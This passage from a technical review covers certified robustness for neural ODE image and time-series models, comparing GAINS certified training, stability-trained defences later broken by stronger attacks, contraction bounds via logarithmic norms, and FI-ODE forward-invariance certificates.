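Linear bound propagation already has an upper line for ReLU. Here u₂ − u₁ = −0.1 + 0.4z, which ranges over [−0.5, 0.3]. The line through the end values gives ReLU(u₂ − u₁) ≤ 0.15 + 0.15z, so

y ≤ 1.15 + 0.35z.

This line equals the larger of the two original bounds at both ends, 0.8 at z = −1 and 1.5 at z = 1, so in one dimension no line could be a tighter bound. GAINS merges more than two bounds pair by pair, and it treats lower bounds the same way.

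In higher dimensions the result is no longer optimal. On random sets of four bounds, a linear program with sampled corners was more precise in up to about 75 dimensions, but took around 100,000 times as long. Above about 75 dimensions, the ReLU method was also more precise, because the sampled program needed a large correction to become valid. Certifying one image involves several hundred such merges, so even the sampled program would be far too slow.

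For each neuron, GAINS computes interval bounds and several versions of the linear bounds and keeps the tightest. On Fashion-MNIST, this combination certified more images than either kind of bound alone, and linear bounds alone did better than interval bounds alone.

### Counting the solver steps

Zeqiri and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction in running time from O(exp(d) + exp(T)) to O(d + T² log² T), where d is the dimension of the state and T the final time. The second term comes from counting nodes:

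- For each step length, the graph contains at most T/h_min different times, where h_min is the minimum step. This gives the factor T.
- The step lengths lie between h_min and T and differ by powers of α, so there are about log(T/h_min)/log α of them. This gives the factor log T.
- A graph with v nodes has at most v(v − 1)/2 edges, which squares the product.

With T = 1, h_min = 0.02 and α = 2, there can be up to 50 × 5.6 ≈ 282 nodes and about 39,600 edges. The edge bound is very loose. Each node has at most three successors, so the graph has at most 846 edges, and their number grows only like T log T. The computation needed for the linear bounds can still grow quadratically, because each node's bounds may need their own backward pass through everything before it, as in CROWN.

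The term in d is less convincing. The derivation counts solver steps, but the work in each step depends on the size of the network, so the total is the product of the step count and the work per step, not their sum. The ReLU trick removes the exponential dependence on d that comes from merging bounds exactly.

GAINS's polynomial running time does not conflict with the NP-completeness result for discretised neural ODEs, because Bournez and colleagues require an exact answer, while GAINS can return "unknown". Their analysis supports the focus on T, since they conclude that the computation needed for exact verification grows with the number of steps and not with the width of the network.

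### Training on a sample of the graph

Certified training needs bounds for every training image in every pass through the data, and computing the full graph each time would take too long. GAINS samples up to eight step sequences from the graph, computes interval bounds along each, and trains on the resulting worst-case loss. The training loss is

(1 − ⅔r) · clean loss + ⅔r · worst-case loss + 0.01 · width of the output box,

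where r rises from 0 to 1 as the perturbation radius grows to its target. At the end of training, the worst-case loss thus has twice the weight of the clean one. Before this, the network goes through 50 epochs of warm-up with two fixed Euler steps and a tiny radius.

The sample can miss some step sequences, so this loss is not a true upper bound on the worst case. This affects how well the training works but not the later certification proofs, which use the whole graph.

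Early in training, the sampled sequences stay close to the reference sequence, which the solver uses for the unperturbed image. Later they spread over the whole graph. Zeqiri and colleagues suggest that wide sampling from the start includes too many sequences that exist only because the bounds are still loose. In their own comparison, however, the sampling hardly mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, training on the reference sequence alone gave a certified accuracy of 60.7% at ε = 0.1 and 54.1% at 0.15. Sampling two to eight sequences gave 61.2% and 54.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The network seems to learn tight bounds along one step sequence that carry over to neighbouring sequences.

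### Digits and clothing

The classifiers consist of two convolutional layers, one ODE block with T = 1, an average over the image positions, and a linear output layer. The dynamics f contain two convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and take the time t as an extra input. The ODE block is nonlinear, unlike those in NNVODE's MNIST tests, and NNVODE could not use CORA to analyze it because it contains ReLUs. GAINS can handle both ReLUs and time dependence because it never bounds a truncation error.

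The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over three runs on the first 1,000 test images. Each pair shows adversarial accuracy under PGD with 200 iterations, then certified accuracy.

| Data | Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8 | 23.2 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 |
| | Adversarial, at 0.11 | 99.2 | 95.4 / 0 | 88.3 / 0 | 59.4 / 0 |
| | Certified, at 0.11 | 95.5 | 91.5 / 89.0 | 84.0 / 47.2 | 21.4 / 0.2 |
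| | Certified, at 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 / 86.8 | 86.8 / 83.7 | 84.5 / 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 88.6 | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |
| | Adversarial, at 0.11 | 80.9 | 70.2 / 0 | 47.1 / 0 | – |
| | Certified, at 0.11 | 75.1 | 65.7 / 62.5 | 21.1 / 13.3 | – |
| | Certified, at 0.16 | 71.5 | 64.0 / about 61 | 60.1 / 55.0 | – |

A radius of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, more than twelve times the largest radius in the NNVODE tests that let every pixel vary. For the MNIST model trained at 0.11, the true robust accuracy at this radius must lie between 89.0% and 91.5%, so robustness is undecided for only about 2.5% of the tested images.

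The guarantee does not extend far beyond the training radius. At 0.15, the same model's certified accuracy falls to 47.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between runs, and at 0.2 it is almost zero. Part of the drop reflects a real weakness rather than loose bounds, since at 0.2 the attack leaves only 21.4% of the images correctly classified, far fewer than after adversarial training. Training at 0.22 solves the problem but reduces clean accuracy to 91.8%.

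Zeqiri and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy moderate. Even at the smaller training radius, the error rate rises from 1.2% to 4.5% on MNIST and from 11.4% to 24.9% on Fashion-MNIST. They also compared GAINS with TisODE, a defence that trains neighbouring trajectories to stay close but gives no certificate. The TisODE model had three times as many parameters and a clean accuracy of 99.3%. Under attack at 0.1, its accuracy was 93.1%, against 88.5% for the GAINS model trained at 0.22. At 0.2, its accuracy fell to 55.5%, against 84.5% for the GAINS model.

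An additional test on CIFAR-10 gave a clean accuracy of 60.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.1% at ε = 0.001. The paper presents this as evidence that the method scales to colour photographs. The test shows that the algorithm can process the larger inputs, but the certificate has no practical value because ε is only about a quarter of a grey level. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so no other such image lies within the radius.

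### Forecasts for intensive-care patients

Irregular time series are a more natural use for neural ODEs, because the model can be evaluated at any time. PhysioNet contains 8,000 records of intensive-care patients, each covering up to 48 hours, with 35 quantities measured at irregular times. The task is to predict a patient's last measurement without the data from the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. An encoder takes the earlier measurements and produces a 20-dimensional starting state, which an ODE block then integrates forward to the time of the last measurement.

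A forecast has no class to preserve, so Zeqiri and colleagues compare errors. A forecast counts as robust if no allowed perturbation raises its mean absolute error above 1.1 times its original error plus 0.01. If the original error is 0.5, the perturbed one must not exceed 0.56. Most quantities are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so for them ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. The table covers the 400 test records and again gives means over three runs.

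| Hours withheld | Training | Mean error | Certified, ε = 0.05 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Standard | 0.474 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Certified, at 0.1 | 0.511 | 93.0% | 60.4% | 24.2% |
| | Certified, at 0.2 | 0.576 | 99.8% | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| 12 | Standard | 0.499 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Certified, at 0.1 | 0.509 | 94.5% | 55.8% | 17.2% |
| | Certified, at 0.2 | 0.529 | 98.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% |
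| 24 | Standard | 0.512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Certified, at 0.1 | 0.515 | 96.2% | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| | Certified, at 0.2 | 0.537 | 99.1% | 89.4% | 50.5% |

Certified training raises the error only slightly in most cases. It was unstable on long series because the bounds grow exponentially over many solver steps. The researchers therefore perturbed only the first tenth of each series at the start of training and gradually extended the perturbation to the whole series.

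These percentages need more caution than those for images. A model that ignored its input and always made the same forecast would pass the test on every record. A large original error also makes the test easier to pass, since the allowed increase is proportional to it. The most robust model at ε = 0.2, with 70.5%, is also the least accurate. It uses data up to 6 hours before the target but predicts worse than a standard model whose data stop 24 hours before. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that having more input measurements loosens the bounds during training. Training may then have made the model rely less on recent measurements, which would make it robust but less useful to a doctor. The 70.5% also had a standard deviation of 18.9 points between runs.

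### When nothing is certified

GAINS certified no images or forecasts for any model trained with standard or adversarial training. Some of these models may still be robust. The adversarially trained MNIST model withstood the attack on 95.4% of the images at ε = 0.1, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 95.4%.

For the forecasting models, the zero partly reflects a numerical failure. Zeqiri and colleagues warn in the instructions for their code that certifying the standard models will probably fail because of overflow errors. The bounds exceed the largest number the computer can represent, so the failure gives no information about the model. At ε = 0.05, between 54% and 70% of these models' forecasts withstood the attack.

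*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) reports that adaptive steps can make attacks unreliable, so attacks can't settle the matter either. A tighter verifier could raise the lower end of the range. GAINS does not use branch and bound, which could be added by splitting the starting box or by splitting on the solver's decisions to accept or reject a step.

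Recurrent networks, which also repeat the same operations, have the same problem. Xie and Alanwar tested several verifiers on recurrent models that read documents one word at a time. None certified any document for a normally trained model.

### A certificate for one solver

A GAINS certificate holds only for the controlled solver with its stored first step, tolerance and factor α. Like a proof for an unrolled solver, it does not cover the exact flow, and it no longer applies if a user switches to ordinary dopri5. If a classifier runs with the controlled solver, that solver is the right one to certify, and the accuracy comparison gives little reason to prefer ordinary dopri5.

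Extending the proof to the exact flow would require an error bound like the one Sayed and colleagues derived for a single Euler step, but such a bound would be hard to obtain for these models. The usual remainder for one step of a fifth-order method contains the sixth derivative of the trajectory, and the ReLUs in f rule out even a continuous second derivative. A cruder bound could use only a Lipschitz constant, but it would fail to capture most of the method's accuracy.

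Verifiers for neural operators, networks that map functions to functions, face a similar gap because a computer evaluates these functions only at grid points. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) closes it by propagating bounds on the derivatives as well as the values. The derivative bounds limit how much a function can change between grid points, so the certificate covers every point in between. The equivalent for a neural ODE is to enclose the tube, which GAINS did not need to do.

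Rounding could matter too. Xie and Alanwar found that some lower bounds in their tests were higher than the margin at the unperturbed input, which is impossible in exact arithmetic. GAINS computes its bounds in the standard machine-learning library PyTorch, and the paper does not discuss rounding. With a controlled solver, rounding an error estimate very close to 1 could also make the deployed program reject a step that the verifier treats as always accepted. The graph might then omit the resulting step sequence.

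It is also unclear how much the adaptive steps contribute. The paper gives no certified accuracy for the same networks with a fixed-step solver, which would need no graph and no merging. The warm-up phase already trains the networks with two Euler steps. If the fixed-step version reached the same certified accuracy on MNIST, it would be the better choice there because it is simpler. The case for adaptive steps is stronger for the medical data, where the integration time differs from patient to patient.

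Research since 2023 has mostly returned to the exact flow, and no one seems to have published an extension of the trajectory graph to larger models or other solvers. In the introduction to their 2025 paper on residual networks, Sayed and colleagues listed the sampling methods, NNVODE and the boundary method as existing verifiers, but not GAINS. In 2026 Sayed still described formal guarantees for neural ODEs as barely studied. The newer interval methods work on the differential equation itself, and their nonlinear test models have at most 12 states, compared with 512 in the GAINS classifiers.

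## Stability training: what attacks found and what contraction proves

GAINS makes a classifier certifiable by training it on bounds. Other researchers have tried to make neural ODEs robust by training the dynamics to keep neighbouring trajectories close together. Most of them tested their models with attacks, and several of the best results did not hold up under stronger attacks. Contraction theory starts from the same idea and can provide a proof of robustness.

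### Trajectories that stay apart, but how far?

In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019), Yan, Du and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks of almost the same architecture and number of parameters. They trained both kinds of network on clean and noisy images, then attacked the images that each model had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage still classified correctly under PGD on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs.

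| Data and radius | Convolutional | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 32.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet subset, 3/255 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| ImageNet subset, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that trajectories cannot cross. In one dimension, a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them, so the outer two limit how far a perturbation can move the output. But non-crossing does not limit how far apart the outer two get. Under dx/dt = 5x, trajectories from 0.9 and 1.1 never cross, yet at time 1 they are about 30 apart. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory that starts between two others can go around them, so they do not confine it. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of continuity, because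 the neural ODE applied its block ten times, in Euler steps of 0.1, while the convolutional network applied its block once.

TisODE, the variant in the last column, removes the time dependence of f and penalizes the speed |f| between the output time T and 2T, so that states come to rest after T. The justification for this penalty is based on a perturbed state that the original trajectory reaches a little later. The perturbed output is then the original trajectory's state a little after T, which is close to the original output if the motion has almost stopped. This covers only perturbations along the trajectory, and an attacker can choose any other direction. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, give f = 0 as a counterexample. Its trajectories never cross and are always at rest, but every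 perturbation reaches the output unchanged.

### A resting point for every image

Kang and colleagues designed their model, SODEF, to make perturbations die out. Training aims to place the starting state of each clean image near a stable equilibrium, a resting point that attracts all nearby states. A resting point is stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts. Computing eigenvalues during training takes a lot of computation, so SODEF uses a simpler penalty that pushes each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to be negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. SODEF also fixes the weights of the output layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible.

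Kang and colleagues tested SODEF on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They reported an accuracy under attack of 79.1% for SODEF, compared with 1.3% for a plain neural ODE and 4.1% for TisODE.

SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack depended heavily on the final time T, which should have raised suspicion. It was 4.9% at T = 5, 30.7% at T = 7 and 78.8% at T = 8. A layer that shrinks perturbations also shrinks the gradients that an attack computes through it, so beyond some T they may be too small for the attack to use. Square, one of AutoAttack's four components, needs no gradients, but it was too weak here to show whether the robustness was real. On the network without an ODE layer, Square alone left 84.5% of the images correctly classified, while the full AutoAttack left none.

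A transfer attack avoids this problem by computing the perturbed images on a different network. When Kang and colleagues used an ordinary residual network for this on CIFAR-10, SODEF's accuracy under PGD fell from 55.6% to 34%. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without, so this result suggests that the direct attack had failed for technical reasons. Kang and colleagues mention masked gradients as a possible cause.

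*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) then retested the version of SODEF that sits on top of an adversarially trained network. Kang and colleagues had reported that SODEF raised this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 57.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Their tests included a transfer attack using AutoAttack, which returns the unperturbed image whenever it fails on the source network, so most of the transferred images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead maximised the loss on every image and transferred the results. The reported improvement disappeared. On 1,000 test images, the network's accuracy was 52.2% with SODEF and 53.9% without it, a small difference of 17 images.

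### Attacks that got past the solver

*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* presents a new defence and then breaks it. The model, SONet, splits the state into two parts, x and z:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx), dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz),

where σ is an increasing activation and γ a small damping factor. Without σ and γ the two parts turn into each other as in the rotation example, and all distances stay the same. A second model, SOBlock, uses such a block only as the first layer of a residual network.

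Both models were trained without adversarial images. The table compares them with an adversarially trained residual network on CIFAR-10, under attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). PGD follows the gradient of the training loss, while CW, the Carlini–Wagner attack, follows the gradient of the gap between class scores. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points instead of computing it directly.

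| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| SOBlock | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial training | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

Under PGD alone, SOBlock looks better than adversarial training in every column. Under CW it gets every image wrong.

The paper attributes PGD's failure to the adaptive solver. In a test with a larger residual network, SOBlock kept 71.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the adaptive solver dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, and 63.9% at a tolerance of 0.001. Its accuracy fell to 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. A plain neural ODE showed the same pattern, with 42.7%, 36.2% and 0%. The attack also shifts the solver's steps. Over 1,000 iterations, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 at the looser tolerance, but only from 0.097 to 0.094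 at the tighter one. The input therefore affects the loss partly through the step lengths, which disturbs the gradient more at looser tolerances.

This is probably not the whole explanation. CW backpropagates through the same adaptive solver and succeeds completely against SOBlock, so the gradients still carry usable information and the choice of loss must matter too. Zeqiri and colleagues summarise the finding as robustness that appears only with adaptive solvers, but Yan and colleagues measured robustness with fixed Euler steps. Yan and colleagues also used weight decay and noisy training images, which SONet did not, and these may account for some of the robustness they measured.

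### Energy functions as classifiers

More recent work still relies mostly on attacks. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) introduces Zubov-Net, in which each class has a resting point and a learned energy function that is zero there. The model chooses the class whose energy is lowest at the final state. A consistency loss, taken from a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, is zero exactly when the region that the energy function assigns to each class matches the region from which trajectories flow to that class's resting point.

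The model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.3%. Luo and colleagues tested it with five gradient attacks at radii of 8/255 and 16/255. At 8/255 its accuracy was 56.8% under the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 59.9% under PGD, 75.0% under BIM (PGD without the random start), 58.0% under APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) and 44.9% under Jitter (a variant with a different loss).

These figures are poor evidence of true robustness because the attacks were weak. They ran for only ten iterations, and PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM. Doubling the radius lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.6 points. An undefended residual network kept 52.5% accuracy under the same PGD attack, whereas SOBlock with a fixed-step solver fell to 0% at nearly the same radius. Luo and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 16/255. Zubov-Net kept 6.8%, compared with 4.3% for LyaNet, an earlier stability-trained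 neural ODE, and between 12% and 25% for three adversarially trained networks. Combining Zubov-Net with adversarial training gave 25.8%, less than a point above the best of those three.

The paper contains a theorem that gives a certified radius, assuming the consistency loss is exactly zero at every state in the region. Training only makes this loss small at sampled states, so the theorem certifies none of the trained models. Luo and colleagues list the case of an approximately minimised loss as future work.

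### The logarithmic norm

A proof needs a bound on the distance between two trajectories that holds for all perturbations. Let x(t) and y(t) be two trajectories and δ = x − y. The squared distance changes at the rate

d/dt ‖δ‖² = 2 δ·(f(x) − f(y)) = 2 δ·Jδ,

where J is the average Jacobian of f along the straight line from y to x. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part moves δ at right angles to itself and so does not change its length. Only the symmetric part counts, and δ·Jδ is at most its largest eigenvalue times ‖δ‖². That eigenvalue is the logarithmic norm of J. If μ is an upper bound on it at all states between the two trajectories, then d/dt ‖δ‖ ≤ μ‖δ‖ and

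‖δ(T)‖ ≤ e^(μT) ‖δ(0)‖.

*Contractivity of neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on this bound, which replaces the Lipschitz constant L in Gronwall's bound e^(LT) with the logarithmic norm μ. Unlike L, μ can be negative. For both dx/dt = 5x and dx/dt = −5x, L is 5, so Gronwall's bound gives a factor of 148 at T = 1. Their logarithmic norms are 5 and −5, which give the correct factors of 148 and 1/148. A flow with μ < 0 is contracting, meaning that all its trajectories approach each other.

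The system dx/dt = Ax, where A has the rows (−1, −3) and (3, −1), turns the plane by 3 radians and shrinks it by a factor of e over unit time. The vector field's Lipschitz constant is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16. The symmetric part of A has −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so μ = −1. Enclosing boxes with sides parallel to the axes grow at the rate −1 + 3 = 2.

| Method | Growth factor over unit time |
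|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 23.6 |
| Upright boxes | 7.4 |
| Logarithmic norm | 0.37 |
| Exact flow | 0.37 |

The logarithmic norm is exact here because rotation is antisymmetric and contributes nothing to it, but it is not always exact. The matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has μ = 4, which gives a bound of e^4 ≈ 54.6 over unit time, while the true factor is 3.7. Measuring the first coordinate in units ten times as large lowers the logarithmic norm to −0.5. Converting back to the original units introduces a factor of up to 10, so the bound becomes 10·e^(−0.5) ≈ 6.1.

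Both eigenvalues of this last matrix are −1, yet it enlarges some perturbations almost fourfold before they die out. Therefore, eigenvalues alone do not bound the effect of a perturbation at a finite time T. Guglielmi and colleagues add that when the Jacobian changes along a trajectory, perturbations may never die out, even if its eigenvalues have negative real parts at every moment. The stability proof for SONet relies on inferring from negative real parts that perturbations eventually die out.

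SODEF's condition on the rows is stronger than its eigenvalue argument suggests. To compute a matrix's logarithmic norm in the ℓ∞ norm, add each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries, then take the largest sum. SODEF's row condition makes that sum negative. If the condition held at every state between the perturbed trajectories, it would prove contraction in the ℓ∞ norm. But SODEF penalises violations only on average, and only at the starting states of the training images.

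### From a margin to a radius

Let m_j be the margin of the correct class y over class j at the final state of a clean image, and let w_y and w_j be the output weights for the two classes. Moving the final state by a distance d changes this margin by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ d. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, a change of Euclidean length ε in the image moves the final state by at most K e^(μT) ε. The classification is therefore certain to stay the same for every

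ε < m_j / (‖w_y − w_j‖ K e^(μT)), for all j ≠ y.

Suppose the smallest margin is 2, the weights of the two classes differ by a vector of length 2, and the ODE block is the rotating example. Without an encoder, the logarithmic norm gives a certified radius of 2.7, and the Lipschitz constant gives 0.042. Placing an encoder with K = 10 before the ODE block reduces the larger radius to 0.27. For an image with 784 pixels, a change of ε in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 28ε, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is about 0.0097, or 2.5 grey levels.

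Once μ and K are known, certifying one image takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. If the bound on μ holds everywhere, the verifier does not have to enclose the reachable set step by step, so there is no wrapping. If the bound holds only in some region, the verifier must also show that the trajectories stay there.

The certificate covers the exact flow. An Euler step of length h multiplies distances in the rotating example by √((1 − h)² + 9h²), which is below 1 only for h < 0.2. A single step of length 1, which is a residual block, triples every perturbation. A contracting neural ODE can therefore become an expanding network if the solver's steps are too long.

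### Making a network contract

Guglielmi and colleagues study blocks of the form dx/dt = σ(Ax + b). The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' activation slopes. If the slopes lie between m and 1, the verifier needs the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all such D. For the matrix A of the rotating example, if the first neuron has slope 1 and the second is saturated, with slope 0, DA has the rows (−1, −3) and (0, 0). Its logarithmic norm is about 1.08, so the contraction is lost. Contraction holds for every combination of slopes only if all slopes stay above about 0.52, which rules out tanh, ReLU and a leaky ReLU whose smaller slope is 0.1.

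To remedy this, Guglielmi and colleagues replace A with A − δI, with δ as small as possible. This pulls each state variable towards rest. For slopes between 0.1 and 1, the example needs δ ≈ 3.3, which is larger than the absolute value of any entry in A. They apply the method while training a one-layer neural ODE for MNIST, which becomes more robust to attacks than the original. When weights change over time, the integral of μ replaces μT in the bound, so a block may expand for a while if it contracts enough at other times.

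Finding the worst D is hard. The largest eigenvalue is a convex function of D, so its maximum lies at a corner, where every slope is either m or 1, but n neurons have 2^n corners. Guglielmi and colleagues search by following the gradient of the eigenvalue. This search matches the exact answer on small matrices but can stop at a local maximum, which would make the computed μ too small and the radius too large. A sound certificate needs an upper bound on μ, for example from the ℓ∞ norm, where each row can be checked separately.

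Another approach builds contraction into the formula for f. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, let the state move down the slope of a convex energy function while an antisymmetric matrix turns it sideways. Contraction follows if the downhill part, with strength γ, is strong enough relative to the turning. Training changes the energy function, so they recompute γ after each update. They compared these models with residual networks on MNIST, using random noise instead of attacks:

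| Layers | Model | Training images | Test images | Gaussian noise, variance 0.05 | 20% of pixels black or white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 98.9% | 97.0% | 63.0% | 42.0% |
| | Contractive | 94.0% | 92.4% | 81.3% | 63.8% |
| 8 | Residual | 99.1% | 97.3% | 33.0% | 28.1% |
| | Contractive | 89.6% | 89.0% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| 12 | Residual | 99.1% | 96.9% | 39.1% | 29.8% |
| | Contractive | 90.0% | 89.8% | 85.7% | 72.8% |

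The contractive models lose 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gain up to 53 on noisy ones. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, and the paper gives no certified accuracy for MNIST.

The networks in this test use Euler steps of 0.1, which the contraction theorem does not cover. Let K be the weight matrix inside f. If the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK is 1, the theorem requires γ of at least about 25 with the paper's settings. One Euler step then multiplies some perturbations by about 1.5. Certifying the network with the theorem would require much shorter steps or a separate bound for the Euler step.

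Later methods are meant to interfere less with training. *Improving the robustness of neural odes with minimal weight perturbation*, a 2025 follow-up by De Marinis, Guglielmi and others, stabilises a trained network while changing its weights as little as possible. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) adds a term to the training loss of convolutional models to encourage contraction. Such a term does not guarantee contraction, so a certificate still requires a bound on μ for the trained network.

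### Why classes need some expansion

The contractive models in the table also do worse on their own training images, so they underfit the data as well as generalising poorly. Zakwan and colleagues expect some loss of flexibility to be unavoidable, because all trajectories of a contracting system converge to a single one. Contraction pulls images of different classes together just as it does an image and its perturbed copy. Luo and colleagues make the same objection to methods that force every state towards one equilibrium, since this shrinks the margins between classes.

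If a block multiplies every distance by 0.37, it also multiplies the margins by 0.37, and the radius formula gives the same certified radius as without the block. To gain robustness, a block has to shrink the differences within a class more than the differences between classes. A uniformly contracting block can do this to some extent by contracting faster in some directions than in others, but it can never move two nearby states from different classes farther apart. The encoder has to separate them first, which may require a larger K and so a smaller radius.

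The equation dx/dt = x − x³ pushes some nearby states apart. It has stable resting points at −1 and 1, which could stand for two classes. States at −0.01 and 0.01 move away from each other and end up near different resting points, so the flow cannot be contracting everywhere. The derivative of x − x³ is 1 − 3x², which is positive near zero and negative wherever |x| > 0.58. Suppose an image's starting state is 0.8 and perturbations move it by at most 0.1. The velocity is positive at 0.7 and zero at 1, so every perturbed trajectory stays between 0.7 and 1. In that interval the derivative is at most −0.47, so perturbations shrink by a factor of at least 1.6 per unit time. The velocities at the two ends of the interval are enough to prove that the class cannot change, without any bound on the distance between trajectories.

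## FI-ODE: certifying that the state never leaves the correct class region

For dx/dt = x − x³, the velocities at 0.7 and 1 were enough to show that no trajectory leaves the interval between them. This interval is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory inside it stays inside at all later times. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used this property in *FI-ODE* to certify image classifiers and a controller. They trained a neural ODE to make the set of states that give the correct class forward invariant. Then they proved, image by image, that the set stays invariant under every perturbation within the radius.

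### Checking velocities on the boundary

In more than one dimension, the boundary of a region is a curve or a surface, and at every point of it the velocity must not point outwards. To express this, describe the region as the set of states z with V(z) ≤ c, for some function V and constant c. Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(z) · f(z),

where ∇V is the vector of V's partial derivatives. If ∇V is nonzero on the boundary and this rate is zero or negative at every state with V(z) = c, no trajectory can leave the region. This is a theorem of Mitio Nagumo from 1942. If the rate is zero or negative everywhere, V is a Lyapunov function, and every region of the form V ≤ c is forward invariant. Control engineers often use a barrier function h = c − V instead, which is positive inside the region and must not fall at its edge.

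The rotation dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x shows how much work this can save. With V = x² + y², dV/dt = 2x(−y) + 2yx = 0, so every disc around the origin is invariant, even though boxes carried through the same flow grow without limit.

The check takes no time steps, so it avoids wrapping and truncation error, and f may contain ReLUs. Neighbouring trajectories also don't have to approach each other, as they do in a contracting flow. But someone has to find a suitable region first, and the verifier then has to check infinitely many boundary points.

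### A reserve for perturbed inputs

In FI-ODE the input x does not set the starting state. It stays in the equation as a parameter, so the state η follows dη/dt = f(η, x). A perturbation of x then changes the velocity at every state. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues require V to fall at a minimum rate on the boundary for the unperturbed input:

∇V · f(η, x) ≤ −ε L_V L_f.

Here L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_f is that of f with respect to x. The proof takes one line. For any perturbation δ of length at most ε,

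∇V · f(η, x + δ) = ∇V · f(η, x) + ∇V · [f(η, x + δ) − f(η, x)] ≤ −ε L_V L_f + L_V · L_f ε = 0.

The last step holds because ∇V has norm at most L_V and the bracket has norm at most L_f ε. Nagumo's theorem then gives invariance for the perturbed input. The argument only requires comparing velocities at the same state and time, so it still holds if the perturbation changes while the model runs.

### Class probabilities as the state

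The state of the classifier is a vector of n class probabilities, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. Every image starts at the uniform point, where each class has probability 1/n, and the image steers the state from there. The function for an image of class y is one minus the margin:

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − max_{j≠y} η_j).

The correct class region is V ≤ 1, and on its decision boundary, V = 1, class y ties with the strongest other class j. There V changes at the rate f_j − f_y. The gradient of V has one entry of −1 and one of 1, so L_V = √2. The network's layers are built so that L_f = 1. The condition therefore becomes

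f_y − f_j ≥ √2 ε at every tie.

For ε = 0.141, class y must pull ahead at a rate of about 0.2. If several classes tie with y, it must pull ahead of each of them at that rate.

The state must also remain a vector of probabilities. A small optimisation layer ensures this by replacing the velocity the network outputs with the nearest one whose entries sum to zero and in which no class's probability falls faster than about twice its current value, so a probability of zero cannot fall further. Suppose the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the network outputs (0.6, 0.1, −0.4). The layer raises the third entry to 0 and lowers the other two by 0.35 each, which gives (0.25, −0.25, 0). The first class's probability then increases relative to the second's at a rate of 0.5, so this boundary point passes for an image of class 1.

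The single number ε L_V L_f accounts for the effect of all possible image perturbations, so the verifier only has to cover a set of ten-dimensional states rather than a set of 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 images. This is the main advantage over methods that propagate a set of images through an encoder and then through the flow.

### What the grid costs

To cover the decision boundary, Huang and colleagues use all probability vectors on it whose entries are multiples of 1/N. They call these points samples, although the grid is deterministic. They prove that every boundary point lies within 1/N of a grid point in each coordinate, and therefore within √n/N in Euclidean distance. If f has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to the state, f_y − f_j at the boundary point differs from its value at that grid point by at most √2 · √n/N. With ten classes and N = 40, this bound is 0.11, so the rate at each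 grid point must be at least 0.31 instead of 0.2.

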